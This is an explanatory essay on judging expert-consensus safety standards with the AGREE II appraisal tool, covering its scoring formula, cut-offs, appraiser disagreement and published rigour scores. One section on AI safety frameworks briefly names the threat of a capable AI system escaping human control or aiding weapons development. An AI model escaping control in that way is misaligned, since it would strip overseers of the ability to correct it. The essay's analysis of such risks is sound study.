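# Appraising expert-consensus safety standards when systematic evidence is scarce

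## What expert-consensus safety standards are, and what can be judged in them

An expert-consensus safety standard is a document that sets out what people must or should do to keep a hazard at an acceptable level, based mainly on the agreed judgement of experts. There are such standards for radiation in hospitals, hazards to pregnant workers, infection in schools and, since 2023, the most capable AI systems. Experts rely on judgement because the studies that would test the rules are missing, would be unethical or are not yet possible.

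People who have to rely on these documents, or choose between them, therefore need a way to judge them. Medical researchers have long judged advice documents with appraisal tools, which are fixed lists of questions that often produce a score. The most used, AGREE II, has also been applied outside clinical medicine. In *Quality of guidelines for the management and prevention of occupational risks*, Lupia, Solà and colleagues (2026) used it to assess 31 documents on protecting pregnant women from hazards at work, some from medical societies and others from safety regulators, a labour union and an insurer. Whether a medical tool suits such documents depends on what they are and what the appraiser wants to know about them.

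### Guidelines, consensus statements and safety standards

A guideline is a document of recommendations for practice, and in medicine the word implies a method. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines guidelines as recommendations that aim to optimise patient care and draw on a systematic review of evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. In a systematic review, the reviewers fix their question and methods in advance, then find, select, assess and summarise the relevant studies. One example of a guideline is the Royal College of Physicians' 2009 guideline on physical work and shift work in pregnancy, whose method of development Lupia and colleagues rated highest of the 31 they rated.

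A consensus statement bases its recommendations mainly on agreement among a panel of experts. Morizane, Kawai and Kojimahara (2025), in *Proposed New Definitions of Practice Guidelines for Health and Health Care*, reserve the term for when people need recommendations but a systematic review is not feasible. The panel then relies on agreement, logical reasoning and the limited data available. *Consensus methods in patellofemoral pain* (2024), a review of research on knee pain, also requires the panel to measure its agreement by a vote. A group that declares its view without a vote may still issue a position statement. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, quote a typical example, a set of recommendations on screening and treating lung disease in people with systemic sclerosis. The organisers used the Delphi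 method, in which panellists answer repeated anonymous questionnaires and receive feedback between rounds. Relatively few of the statements reached agreement, which the organisers attributed to real uncertainty among physicians.

A safety standard is defined by its purpose, whatever method produced it. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary* of standardisation terms defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", which implies that some risk remains and that somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. A short example of a safety standard in this sense is the leaflet on ionising radiation that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote for expectant and breastfeeding mothers. In formal standardisation, the word "standard" has a narrower meaning. The entry for *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission,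 requires a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". According to a note to the entry, standards should draw on science, technology and experience, but the definition itself does not require this.

The categories overlap, and a document's title is a poor guide to which one it belongs in. The British radiation leaflet has "guidelines" in its title. The European Society for Vascular Surgery's 2023 document on radiation safety is both a clinical guideline and a safety standard.

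Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, raise a more serious objection to sorting documents this way. They call the distinction between evidence-based and consensus-based guidelines misguided, because both require consensus. Their argument rests on cases where benefits and harms are closely balanced, such as chemotherapy that prolongs life a little and has severe side effects. A trial can measure both effects, but people still have to agree on whether the extra time is worth the side effects. This seems right, and it narrows what "expert-consensus" can usefully mean. Every guideline panel has to agree on what to advise. The panel behind a consensus statement must also agree on much of what would happen if people followed the advice, because it has no systematic review to help it estimate those effects.

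### Why the evidence is often missing

Rare harms are hard to study because there are few cases to count. If a machine's true accident rate is *p*, the chance that it runs *n* times without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 1,000 runs without an accident are still compatible with an accident rate of 3 in 1,000, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 accident-free runs. Comparing two safety rules to see which prevents more accidents usually takes far more runs.

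Other trials would be possible but unethical, such as randomly assigning pregnant women to work with lead. Researchers can observe women who already work with it, but those women may differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect a pregnancy. Lupia and colleagues note that when the available guidance is unclear, doctors and employers tend to apply the precautionary principle and remove the pregnant woman from her workplace. Even when evidence is thin, this precaution can harm her income and career, and possibly her health.

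A technology or a disease can also be too new to have much systematic evidence. *Rapid development of an evidence- and consensus-based guideline for controlling transmission* (2023), an evaluation of how a panel wrote rules for schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that even the scientists on the panel had to draw on their own lives in the pandemic because the research was incomplete and time was short. Some harms have never happened. Engineers can test components and study near misses, but someone has to judge how far those findings apply to a real accident. A record with no accidents may mean that the safeguards work, or only that an accident has not happened yet.

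Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019), list some more mundane reasons: unpublished data, missing information about local conditions and lack of resources. They describe a World Health Organization panel that had to decide who should perform cryotherapy, a freezing treatment for precancerous changes of the cervix. The panel had evidence suggesting that nurses achieved better results than physicians. During the meeting, the panel learned that junior doctors earned less than nurses in some countries, so a strong recommendation for nurses might have restricted the treatment in poor settings. Nobody had collected salary data beforehand, so the panel members shared what they knew about pay, and the organisers could record it as part of the reasoning.

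Evidence can be scarce in mainstream subjects too. In a study cited by the Institute of Medicine, good and consistent scientific evidence supported only 29 per cent of the recommendations in practice bulletins from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. *The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of guideline-developing organisations use expert opinion to issue recommendations, mainly where evidence is lacking.

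### Evidence, expert opinion, expert evidence and consensus

One household rule is that an adult should never leave a small child alone in the bath, even for a minute. Four different things could support this rule (the numbers that follow are invented).

Schünemann and colleagues define evidence as facts, actual or asserted, that someone intends to use in support of a conclusion. An example is a coroner's file showing that in most of a region's bath drownings the adult had left the room. If a children's doctor writes in a newspaper that leaving the room is never safe, she is giving expert opinion, a conclusion she has drawn with or without studies behind it. She might also report to a safety panel that in ten years she treated eleven children after accidents in the bath, and that in nine cases the adult had gone out. If the panel collects such reports systematically, it has expert evidence.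 Consensus is a stated degree of agreement within a panel, such as nineteen of twenty doctors voting for the rule.

The doctor's nine cases out of eleven are weak evidence. She may remember the striking cases best, and she has no figure for the many children whom adults leave alone for a minute without harm. But another panel member can see these gaps and allow for them, which that colleague couldn't do with only her newspaper column to go on, and would simply have to trust her or not. This is why Schünemann and colleagues want panels to ask experts for their observations first. It is also why they object to listing expert opinion as the lowest grade of evidence, as a Canadian task force did in 1979 and some rankings still do.

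Guideline makers have tried the method on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare and dangerous clotting disorder. They used a structured form to ask experts how many patients they had seen and how large an effect they estimated for each treatment. They pooled the answers, treated them like a published case series, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low under GRADE, which uses a scale from high to very low. The number of patients is an observation, but the estimated effect is partly a judgement, so expert evidence is harder to separate from expert opinion in practice than the definition suggests. Still, the panel could see what each answer was based on, and individual doctors had been treating patients based on far fewer cases.

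The nineteen-to-one vote shows what the doctors believe. It is evidence about the bath only if they formed their views from separate experience. If all nineteen learned the rule from the same leaflet, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the leaflet. The organisers also choose the consensus threshold, the level of agreement that counts as consensus. *Workplace risk assessment criteria for pregnant workers exposed to physical exertion* (2025) proposes limits drawn from legal and medical literature and reports a small vote on them by physicians at a workshop in Croatia. After a discussion, between 20 and 37 people, depending on the question, answered "I agree", "I disagree" or "I'm not sure" on their phones. Their answers show how acceptable they found the limits, but evidence that the limits protect pregnancies has to come from the literature.

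### Four things an appraiser can judge

People who call a safety document good may be praising different things. One is the reporting, meaning how well its authors describe how they made it, including who sat on the panel, who paid, how they looked for studies and how they voted. The ACCORD checklist covers reporting, and Logullo and colleagues state that it is a guide to writing and does not measure quality or rigour. They also warn that a medical society's endorsement may help people to adopt a document but does not guarantee that the work was rigorous.

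Certainty of evidence, a separate matter, is how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. An honest panel can report in full that it found almost no evidence. The Institute of Medicine accepts that guidelines can be trustworthy even in fields with little or no high-quality evidence, provided the process for making them is rigorous and transparent.

A safety standard can also be judged on the soundness of its advice, meaning whether the hazard would stay at an acceptable level if people followed it. This is what most readers care about, and neither good reporting nor a tidy evidence table guarantees it. Lupia and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own tool, AGREE II. It assesses how developers made a guideline and how openly they described the process, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the advice is wrong, and a document with excellent methods may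 rest on old or limited evidence.

Finally, adherence is whether people follow the advice. An appraiser has to check this in workplaces, hospitals or homes, because the document itself doesn't show it. Lupia and colleagues gave poor adherence to existing laws and guidelines as one reason for their study.

A code can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a panel of fire officers and building managers publishes a code for charging electric-bicycle batteries in blocks of flats. It names every panel member and employer, discloses the funding, prints all three rounds of questionnaires and explains each change of wording, so the code is very well reported. The evidence consists of fourteen fire reports from two cities, with no count of the batteries that charged without trouble, so its certainty is very low. The main rule forbids charging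 in a stairwell that is the only way out. This rule is probably sound even without statistics, because a fire there would block the escape route. The panel also unanimously backed a rule against using batteries more than two years old, which may be useless because age could matter much less than damage or a poor charger. A year later, inspectors visit sixty buildings and find batteries charging in the stairwells of forty-one, which suggests that many buildings don't follow the main rule.

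Suppose the caretaker of another building has never heard of the code. She tapes up a one-line notice, "No charging on the stairs", and removes any battery she finds there. No panel wrote the notice, and it has no references or update date. An appraiser using a reporting checklist would rate it far below the code, although her residents are probably safer from a stairwell fire than those in the forty-one buildings.

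### AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done the same by May 2024. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose letter grades for these documents and identify four parts they usually contain. The company describes how its systems could lead to catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. It explains how it will test for the dangerous abilities involved. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must add stated safeguards or halt. It also sets up internal procedures to make sure its staff follow these commitments. Like expert-consensus safety standards,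 the frameworks rely on the judgement of people with relevant knowledge. They have to decide where a threshold belongs and which safeguards would suffice, because the technology is new, the worst harms have not occurred, and nobody can ethically stage them. The frameworks can also be appraised on the same points as such standards. Alaga and colleagues ask separately whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it, whether the company will adhere to it, and whether outsiders can check either.

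The main difference is that the company bound by the document also writes it. An AI developer chooses the threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards, whereas an employer who must protect a pregnant radiographer does not draft the regulator's rules on radiation. Alaga and colleagues observe that each developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, since no universal standard of acceptable risk exists. The difference is partly one of degree, because industry experts also sit on ordinary standards committees. But on those committees they need the agreement of people with other interests, and a recognised body has to approve the result. A company can adopt a framework without either step. Alaga and colleagues warn that a company may engage in "safety washing", claiming that its framework is better than it is, and that most of the public lack the expertise to tell.

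## How AGREE II turns a document into scores

AGREE II, the tool that Lupia and colleagues used on the pregnancy documents, consists of 23 statements about a guideline. Appraisers rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and a formula turns their ratings into six percentages. An international group of guideline developers and researchers published the original AGREE tool in 2003 because guidelines varied so much in quality. A successor group, the AGREE Next Steps Consortium, released the second version in 2009. An independent body, the AGREE Research Trust, manages the tool. According to its page *AGREE II Instrument*, the 23 statements have stayed the same since 2010. Updates in 2013 and 2017 added only advice on how to apply the tool and set scoring thresholds.

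### From reading to ratings

The AGREE Next Steps Consortium's *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009) recommends at least two appraisers for each document, and preferably four, to make the result more reliable. Each appraiser reads the whole document and then looks for anything else its developers published about how they made it, such as a technical report or a policy on methods. This search matters for safety standards because a regulator may print its rules in a short leaflet and describe its procedure somewhere else. An appraiser who misses the second document will rate the leaflet as if there had been no procedure.

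The 23 items fall into six domains:

- Scope and purpose (items 1–3) covers the document's aims, the questions it answers and the people it applies to.
- Stakeholder involvement (items 4–6) covers who sat on the panel, whether the panel sought the views of the people affected, and who should use the advice.
- Rigour of development (items 7–14) covers how the panel found evidence and turned it into recommendations.
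- Clarity of presentation (items 15–17) covers whether readers can find the main recommendations and tell exactly what to do.
- Applicability (items 18–21) covers obstacles, practical aids, costs and ways to monitor whether people follow the advice.
- Editorial independence (items 22–23) covers the influence of funders and the panel members' competing interests.

An appraiser gives a 1 when the document contains no relevant information or reports the point very poorly, and a 7 when the reporting is exceptional and meets every criterion in the manual. The manual does not define the ratings in between individually, but they rise as the document meets more criteria. For item 7, on the search for evidence, the criteria are the names of the databases, the period covered, the search terms and the full search strategy. If a panel names its databases and dates but leaves out its search terms, one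 careful appraiser might give it a 3 and another a 5. The AGREE Next Steps Consortium accepts such differences and states that its criteria should guide appraisers' judgement without replacing it.

To calculate a domain score, someone adds up all the appraisers' ratings for the items in that domain and applies this formula:

domain score = (obtained − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100%

The minimum is the total if every appraiser gives every item a 1, and the maximum is the total if they all give 7s. Subtracting the minimum puts the worst possible document at 0 per cent. Without that step, it would get 14 per cent, because 1 is one-seventh of 7.

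In the manual's own example, four appraisers rate the three items on scope and purpose. Their totals are 17, 19, 9 and 8, which add up to 53. The lowest possible sum is 12 and the highest is 84, so the score is (53 − 12)/(84 − 12), or 57 per cent. Scored separately, the four appraisers' ratings come to 78, 89, 33 and 28 per cent, none of which is close to 57. The document would have scored 83 per cent with only the first two appraisers and 31 per cent with only the last two. This is a good reason to use four appraisers and to publish their separate ratings.

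The AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II Instructions* also allow appraisers to agree on shared ratings instead of scoring individually. Shared ratings are tidier, but readers can no longer see disagreements like the one in the manual's example.

The consortium treats the six domains as independent and advises against combining their scores into one number. Instead, the appraisers finish by rating the quality of the whole document from 1 to 7 and stating whether they would recommend it for use ("yes", "yes, with modifications" or "no"). They should take the 23 items into account in both judgements, but the manual has no rule for how much weight to give any item or domain.

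### The eight items on rigour

Rigour of development is the largest domain and the one where a consensus statement can lose the most points. Four of its eight items (7, 8, 9 and 12) cover a search and the evidence it produced. The other four cover work that any expert panel can do, whether or not studies exist. The table lists all eight, with illustrative ratings for an invented safety standard at three stages.

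| Item | What the appraiser looks for | About a search and its evidence? | No search | Search reported, nothing found | Limits of the evidence stated too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Systematic methods of searching for evidence | Yes | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | Clear criteria for selecting evidence | Yes | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | Strengths and limitations of the body of evidence | Yes | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | Clear methods for formulating recommendations | No | 7 | 7 | 7 |
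| 11 | Consideration of benefits, side effects and risks | No | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | Explicit link between recommendations and evidence | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | Review by outside experts before publication | No | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 14 | A procedure for updating | No | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| | Total | | 32 | 44 | 50 |
| | Domain score | | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |

The invented panel did not look for studies but did everything else well. It described its Delphi rounds and printed the votes, including the disagreements. It weighed the benefits and risks of each rule, sent the draft to outside experts, explained what it changed afterwards and set a date for the next revision. A single appraiser gives it four 7s and four 1s, a total of 32. With eight items, the minimum is 8 and the maximum is 56, so the score is (32 − 8)/(56 − 8) = 24/48, or 50 per cent. Adding appraisers who gave the same ratings would not change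 the score.

Suppose that the panel runs a systematic search before it votes, and finds no study that meets its criteria. It publishes the databases, dates and search terms it used, along with the kinds of people, study designs and outcomes it was looking for. The ratings for items 7 and 8 can both rise to 7, because neither item requires the search to find any studies. The score becomes 36/48, or 75 per cent, although the panel has learned only that nobody seems to have studied the hazard.

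The panel then adds a page on the weaknesses of its evidence. There are no direct studies, only some accident reports from a related industry, and those reports probably leave out most minor accidents. If this raises item 9 to 7 as well, the score is 42/48, or 87.5 per cent.

On these ratings, failing to search and report lowers the standard's score by 37.5 percentage points, while the lack of studies lowers it by only the 12.5 points that depend on item 12. The standard may be able to recover some of those 12.5 points, because the AGREE Next Steps Consortium tells appraisers to consider under item 12 whether a panel clearly says so when a recommendation comes mainly from its own opinion. Each one-point step in this domain adds about two percentage points, so a 4 on item 12 would bring the score to almost 94 per cent.

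The ratings in the table are generous. The criteria for item 11 include supporting data on benefits and harms, which a panel without studies may struggle to provide. A 4 on that item would lower all three scores by about six points. The criteria for item 9 refer to study designs and consistency between studies, so a strict appraiser might not give a 7 when there are no studies to describe. Reporting the search would still raise the score most.

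The 50 per cent score is also ambiguous. A 1 stands for missing information, so a panel that searched thoroughly but forgot to report it gets the same rating as a panel that never searched, and a reader cannot check the search in either case.

### Items that seem not to apply

AGREE II has no "not applicable" option, even for items that may seem not to apply, such as rating the search behind a document that never claimed to have one. The consortium lets appraisers either skip such an item and adjust the formula, or rate it 1 and explain why, but it discourages skipping. Appraisers must choose before they start and report their choice.

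This choice can matter more than anything else in the appraisal. If the appraiser rates the four evidence items 1, the invented standard scores 50 per cent. If the appraiser skips them, the four remaining items are all rated 7 and the standard scores 100 per cent. Skipping items 7 and 8 is hard to justify, because a panel can search for studies on any subject. Skipping item 12 is easier to defend when the search has found no evidence to link to the recommendations.

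The consortium designed AGREE II for guidelines on health care, including public health and prevention, but not for guidance on how to organise health services. Many safety standards contain both, such as a limit on radiation dose and rules on who may enter the room.

For consensus statements, the AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II FAQ* permits appraisers to use the tool on clinical recommendations that did not follow standard guideline methods. It adds that such documents "tend to perform poorly", especially on rigour. The scoring arithmetic explains why the Trust expects this, though whether the result is unfair to these documents is a separate dispute.

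### Cut-offs

People who commission an appraisal usually want to know which documents are good enough, but the Trust doesn't define which AGREE II scores count as excellent, average or poor. It sets no levels because people use the tool for different purposes and care about different domains. Many users therefore set their own cut-offs. *Systematic review of current guideline appraisals performed with the Appraisal of Guidelines* (Siering, Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues, 2018) found that a third of users do.

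A common cut-off is 60 per cent. *Methodological quality of clinical practice guidelines with physical activity recommendations for people diagnosed with cancer* counted a guideline as acceptable if it scored at least 60 per cent on rigour and in at least two other domains. *Guidelines for treating child and adolescent obesity* adopted the same rule from an earlier review. *What are the core recommendations for gout management in first line and specialist care* required 60 per cent in the three domains that its reviewers believed mattered most for validity.

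Other appraisals set a higher cut-off. *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations for the management of ANCA-associated vasculitis* (an inflammation of the blood vessels) uses 70 per cent for each domain. Its appraisers acknowledge that no cut-off is established, but trace theirs to a suggestion in the AGREE II instructions. *An Evaluation of Web-Based Clinical Practice Guidelines for Managing Problems Associated with Cannabis Use* uses 65 per cent because earlier research had found that guidelines approved by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council typically score above that level.

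The invented standard with no search fails every one of these cut-offs on rigour, even if it gets full marks in the other five domains. A document with 1s on the four evidence items can score at most 50 per cent for rigour, even with 7s on the other four, as here, so a 60 per cent cut-off rejects it however good its panel was. Once the panel reports a search that found nothing, the standard's rigour score rises to 75 per cent and it passes all the cut-offs.

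Even a partial description of the search could turn a rejected standard into an acceptable one. One appraiser's ratings must add up to 37 to pass 60 per cent, and the standard's total is 32. A 4 on item 7 and a 3 on item 8 would supply the missing five points.

Some users prefer three grades. *The quality assessment of intraabdominal infection guidelines/consensuses in 2 decades* gives a document an A if all six domains reach 60 per cent and a C if three or more fall below 30 per cent. A document gets a B, meaning "recommended after revision", if at least three domains reach 30 per cent but one or more falls short of 60. The invented standard, with 50 per cent in one domain and full marks in the others, gets a B. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Evidence Summary of Folic Acid Supplementation for Prevention of Neural Tube Defects*, used the same letters but defined a B as scores between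 30 and 60 per cent in at least three domains. Read literally, this definition leaves the invented standard without a grade, since only one of its domains is in that range.

The problem did not arise for the consensus documents that Li and colleagues reviewed, because they appraised those with a six-item checklist from JBI, an organisation for evidence-based health care, instead of AGREE II. The checklist covers the credibility and logic of expert opinion. All seven consensus and practice documents passed, while two of the ten guidelines failed on AGREE II. Because the two groups were appraised with different tools, these results do not mean that the consensus documents were better.

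According to the abdominal infection appraisal, the 2017 version of the manual lets users set thresholds by consensus for the domain they consider most important. An appraiser who rejects a document for relying too much on consensus may therefore be using a cut-off that also rests only on consensus. Borrowing a cut-off from an earlier appraisal makes results easier to compare, but it is not evidence that documents scoring above the cut-off keep people safer than documents scoring below it.

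### What drives the overall verdict

The manual has no rule for the two overall judgements, so researchers have tried to work out how appraisers make them. *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* (Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues, 2017) covers 118 publications that reported appraisals, of which only 32 per cent gave results for both overall judgements. Among the 70 that rated overall quality, ten had apparently just averaged the six domain scores, which the consortium advises against.

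For the remaining appraisals, the researchers used regression, which estimates how strongly each domain score is related to the verdict when the other scores stay the same. Rigour had the strongest influence on both judgements. Across the 719 guidelines analysed for overall quality, its coefficient was 0.30, compared with 0.20 for clarity of presentation and less than 0.07 for editorial independence. Across the 761 analysed for the recommendation, a rise of ten percentage points in rigour almost tripled the odds of a "yes" rather than a "no".

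If that pattern held for the invented standard, the 25 points it gained by reporting a search that found nothing would multiply its odds of a "yes" over a "no" by about fifteen. This is a rough guide at best, because the regression compared different guidelines, and those with well-reported searches probably had other strengths that the six scores missed. Still, appraisers clearly give rigour more weight than they would if all six domains counted equally.

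Appraisers' own accounts partly agree. In an online survey, also published as *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II*, Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues (2018) asked users to rate from 0 to 5 how much each item influenced their overall judgements. Users rated items 7 to 12 and both items on editorial independence highest. The survey is weak evidence because only 58 of the 376 people contacted took part, and the researchers could analyse only 51 people's answers.

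The two studies differ on editorial independence. Survey respondents said that it strongly influenced their recommendations, but in the actual appraisals its score had no detectable effect on whether users recommended a guideline. Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues attribute such differences to the methods, since the review used real appraisals and the survey relied on people's impressions of their own behaviour. The real appraisals are better evidence of what influences a recommendation. Appraisers could therefore recommend a document that discloses almost nothing about its funders if it scores well on rigour and clarity. Readers who worry about a sponsor's influence should look at the domain 6 score itself.

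### How often appraisers disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement between appraisers with a coefficient, where 1 means complete agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The cannabis appraisal cites values of 0.63 to 0.84 for domain scores when four people rate each guideline. *Recommendations for Diagnosis and Treatment of Lumbosacral Radicular Pain* cites another study with four appraisers, which found values of 0.66 to 0.93 for single items and the overall quality rating. The two appraisers on the folic acid team reached 0.77 to 0.91. These values are fairly good for a scale with so few fixed points, though the AGREE Research Trust requires no particular level of agreement.

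Members of the same team also tend to reach the same verdict. In the 2017 review, Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues found that appraisers gave consistent answers for 708 (89 per cent) of the 797 guidelines with a recommendation for or against use. Appraisers gave neighbouring answers, such as "yes" and "yes, with modifications", for 53. For another 19, at least one appraiser said "yes" and another said "no".

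A harder test is whether separate teams agree, since colleagues may have trained together and discussed how to read the items. Gianola, Bargeri and colleagues (2022), in *More than one third of clinical practice guidelines on low back pain*, found 17 appraisals of back pain guidelines. Of the 106 guidelines, 43 had been appraised more than once, and one British guideline had been appraised nine times. The researchers compared the domain scores for the 23 guidelines with at least three appraisals. Agreement was almost perfect for 13 and substantial for another five, together 78 per cent of the 23.

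The verdicts matched less well than the scores. Teams had given 19 of these guidelines a label such as "high quality" or "low quality", and all the teams chose the same label for only ten. The teams fully agreed on whether to recommend a guideline in five of 20 cases and disagreed in seven. In the other eight, they had reported their answers too differently to compare. Cut-offs are one likely reason for the mismatch. Two teams that score a guideline at 58 and 62 per cent agree closely, but a cut-off of 60 per cent puts their scores in different classes.

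The teams' scores for the same guideline also sometimes differed widely, which the averages don't show. Gianola and colleagues measured the spread of each domain score by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the teams' results. This range was widest for editorial independence, averaging 39 percentage points. For one Canadian guideline from 2017, it averaged 51 points across all six domains, so readers who each saw a different team's appraisal could have formed very different opinions of that guideline.

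Gianola and colleagues suggest two explanations. Many items combine several pieces of information with no stated weighting, so appraisers may focus on different parts. Teams may also differ in whether they find the supplementary documents. Having only two items may add to the spread in editorial independence. Changing one rating by a single point moves an appraiser's score by eight percentage points in this domain, compared with two in rigour.

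For a safety standard, then, a difference of a few points between two appraisals means little, and a label means even less unless the cut-off is given. The difference between 50 and 75 per cent in the worked example is more reliable, because it depends on whether the document describes a search, which appraisers can check.

### Judging the recommendations themselves

Lupia and colleagues noted that AGREE II does not test the advice itself. The AGREE Next Steps Consortium announced in the 2013 update of the manual that it was working on a companion resource to fill this gap. That resource is AGREE-REX, where REX stands for "Recommendations Excellence".

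With AGREE-REX, an appraiser judges whether advice is credible and whether people could put it into practice. Medical Algorithms' *AGREE-REX criteria for evaluating the quality of the recommendations in a guideline* describes the opening items. For item 1, which covers the evidence, the appraiser considers whether the studies are biased, whether their results agree, how precise the results are, how directly they bear on the problem, and how large the benefits and harms are. Item 2 covers the people who will use the advice, including whether it addresses a problem relevant to them.

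In the invented code for electric-bicycle batteries, the same panel used the same process to produce the sound rule on stairwells and the doubtful rule on old batteries, so the code gets one AGREE II score for rigour that covers both. But an appraiser who examines each recommendation separately can check whether any of the fourteen fire reports recorded the battery's age. If none did, the rule on old batteries is supported only by the panel's vote.

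Appraisals of real guidelines also suggest that the two tools measure different things. Scores on a draft of AGREE-REX correlated only weakly with most AGREE II domain scores, and modestly with the applicability score.

AGREE-REX is no easier than AGREE II for a safety standard that lacks studies, and it may be harder on evidence. A panel that searches carefully and finds nothing can earn full marks on items 7 and 8 of AGREE II, but an appraiser using the first item of AGREE-REX would have no results to rate for consistency or precision.

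## What scores expert-consensus documents receive

Documents based on expert judgement usually score low for rigour, though scores vary widely even among documents on the same hazard. The study most relevant to safety standards is the appraisal of guidance on hazards to pregnant workers, because it deals with workplace rules rather than medical treatment.

### Guidance on protecting pregnant workers

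Lupia and colleagues searched medical databases, guideline libraries and the websites of institutions around the world, read 73 documents in full and kept 31. Three people with long experience of evaluating guidelines and one expert in occupational health independently appraised each document. Before comparing the documents, the researchers set the threshold for moderate rigour at 50 per cent, which they describe as a practical choice that has not been validated. Four documents passed and 27 (87 per cent) fell short, most by a long way. The median score was 21 per cent.

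The Royal College of Physicians' 2009 guideline scored highest, at 85 per cent. The 2023 web guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) scored lowest, with 0 per cent for rigour, although it got 100 per cent for scope and purpose. A zero for rigour is possible only if all four appraisers give the lowest rating to all eight items. They therefore found almost nothing on how HSE looked for evidence, how it arrived at its advice, who checked the advice or when HSE would revise it. Two older HSE leaflets scored 5 and 7 per cent.

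Lupia and colleagues interpret such scores mainly as a sign of poor reporting rather than bad advice. HSE presumably had reasons for what it wrote, but the document doesn't state them. Most of the documents were at least fairly easy to understand, with 24 of the 31 scoring at least 50 per cent for clarity of presentation. The appraisers' overall ratings still closely followed the scores for rigour, and the HSE web guidance got 1 out of 7.

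The 14 documents from government bodies all scored below 40 per cent for rigour, while the four that passed came from professional organisations and scientific societies. One likely reason is that medical societies write for doctors who may want to check the evidence, whereas regulators write largely for employers and workers who need to know what to do.

### Consensus statements compared with guidelines

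The pregnancy study has no separate score for consensus statements. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Consensus Statements in Oncology* (Jacobs, Graham and colleagues, 2014) compares them with guidelines, using documents published in three cancer journals between January 2005 and September 2013. Two people appraised each document, on rigour and editorial independence only. The 34 consensus statements averaged 32 per cent for rigour and the 67 guidelines averaged 64 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (27 to 38 and 59 to 69) are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

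The gap was much smaller in the *European Journal of Cancer*, where consensus statements averaged 36 per cent and guidelines 46. Only 7 of that journal's 13 guidelines documented a systematic review, compared with 49 of the 54 in the other two journals. Guidelines without a documented review seem to score much like consensus statements.

Consensus statements also scored lower on editorial independence, with 53 per cent against 68 for guidelines. Ten of the 34 statements endorsed a product made by their sponsor, compared with two of the 67 guidelines. Nine of those ten statements appeared in one journal, *Current Oncology*. One of the ten, a 2009 Canadian statement on a class of lung cancer drugs, scored 67 per cent for rigour, above the average for guidelines. The drug may have deserved the endorsement, but the rigour score alone would have given a reader no reason to question it.

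Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found a much narrower gap between guidelines and consensus statements among 36 documents on AI in medicine, such as rules for labelling scans or screening for eye disease. Four people appraised each document. The 19 guidelines averaged 44.1 per cent for rigour, the 14 consensus statements 38.5 and the three standards 18.2. The label "guideline" was a weaker sign of systematic methods here than in oncology. Only five of the 19 gave an extensive account of a systematic search, and 12 settled their recommendations through expert consensus, discussion or repeated meetings.

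The three standards scored rather like the HSE web guidance, with 82 per cent for clarity and very little for method. Three documents are too few to support a conclusion about standards in general. More seriously, the study reports some scores above 100 per cent in other domains, one of them almost 117, which the AGREE II formula cannot produce. The calculations or the reporting must contain an error, so a six-point gap between guidelines and consensus statements is weak evidence of a real difference.

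*Clinical practice guidelines and consensus statements for antenatal oral healthcare* (Wilson, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) appraised seven documents on dental care in pregnancy, classing two as evidence-based and five as expert consensus. The two evidence-based documents scored 92 and 93 per cent for rigour. The five consensus documents scored from 3 to 60 per cent and averaged 33, almost the same as the consensus statements in oncology. One of the five, from the California Dental Association, has "Evidence-based Guidelines" in its title.

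### Guidance written in a hurry

Safety bodies often have to give advice before anyone can finish a systematic review. Kowalski, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *Development of rapid guidelines*, appraised 46 guidelines produced on a shortened timetable. The median rigour score was 91 per cent for guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), 71 per cent for those from the World Health Organization (WHO) and 10 per cent for those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

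These figures cover only rapid guidelines, so they do not rank the three bodies' work in general. The three also did different jobs. NICE wrote mostly about chronic diseases and took a median of 21 months, which is too slow for an emergency. WHO took about eight and a half months. CDC, which did not report its timetable, wrote mostly about outbreaks of infections such as influenza, Ebola and Zika. Its interim guidance usually runs to less than three pages and does not describe its methods, so it is almost certain to score low for rigour, but the same documents scored 82 per cent for clarity. WHO's results suggest that a panel can work in less than a year and still score well, but they are little guide to what is possible in a week.

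| Study | Documents | Number | Rigour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupia and colleagues | Guidance on pregnant workers | 31 | 21% (median) |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Cancer consensus statements | 34 | 32% (mean) |
| | Cancer guidelines | 67 | 64% (mean) |
| Wang and colleagues | Consensus statements on medical AI | 14 | 38.5% (mean) |
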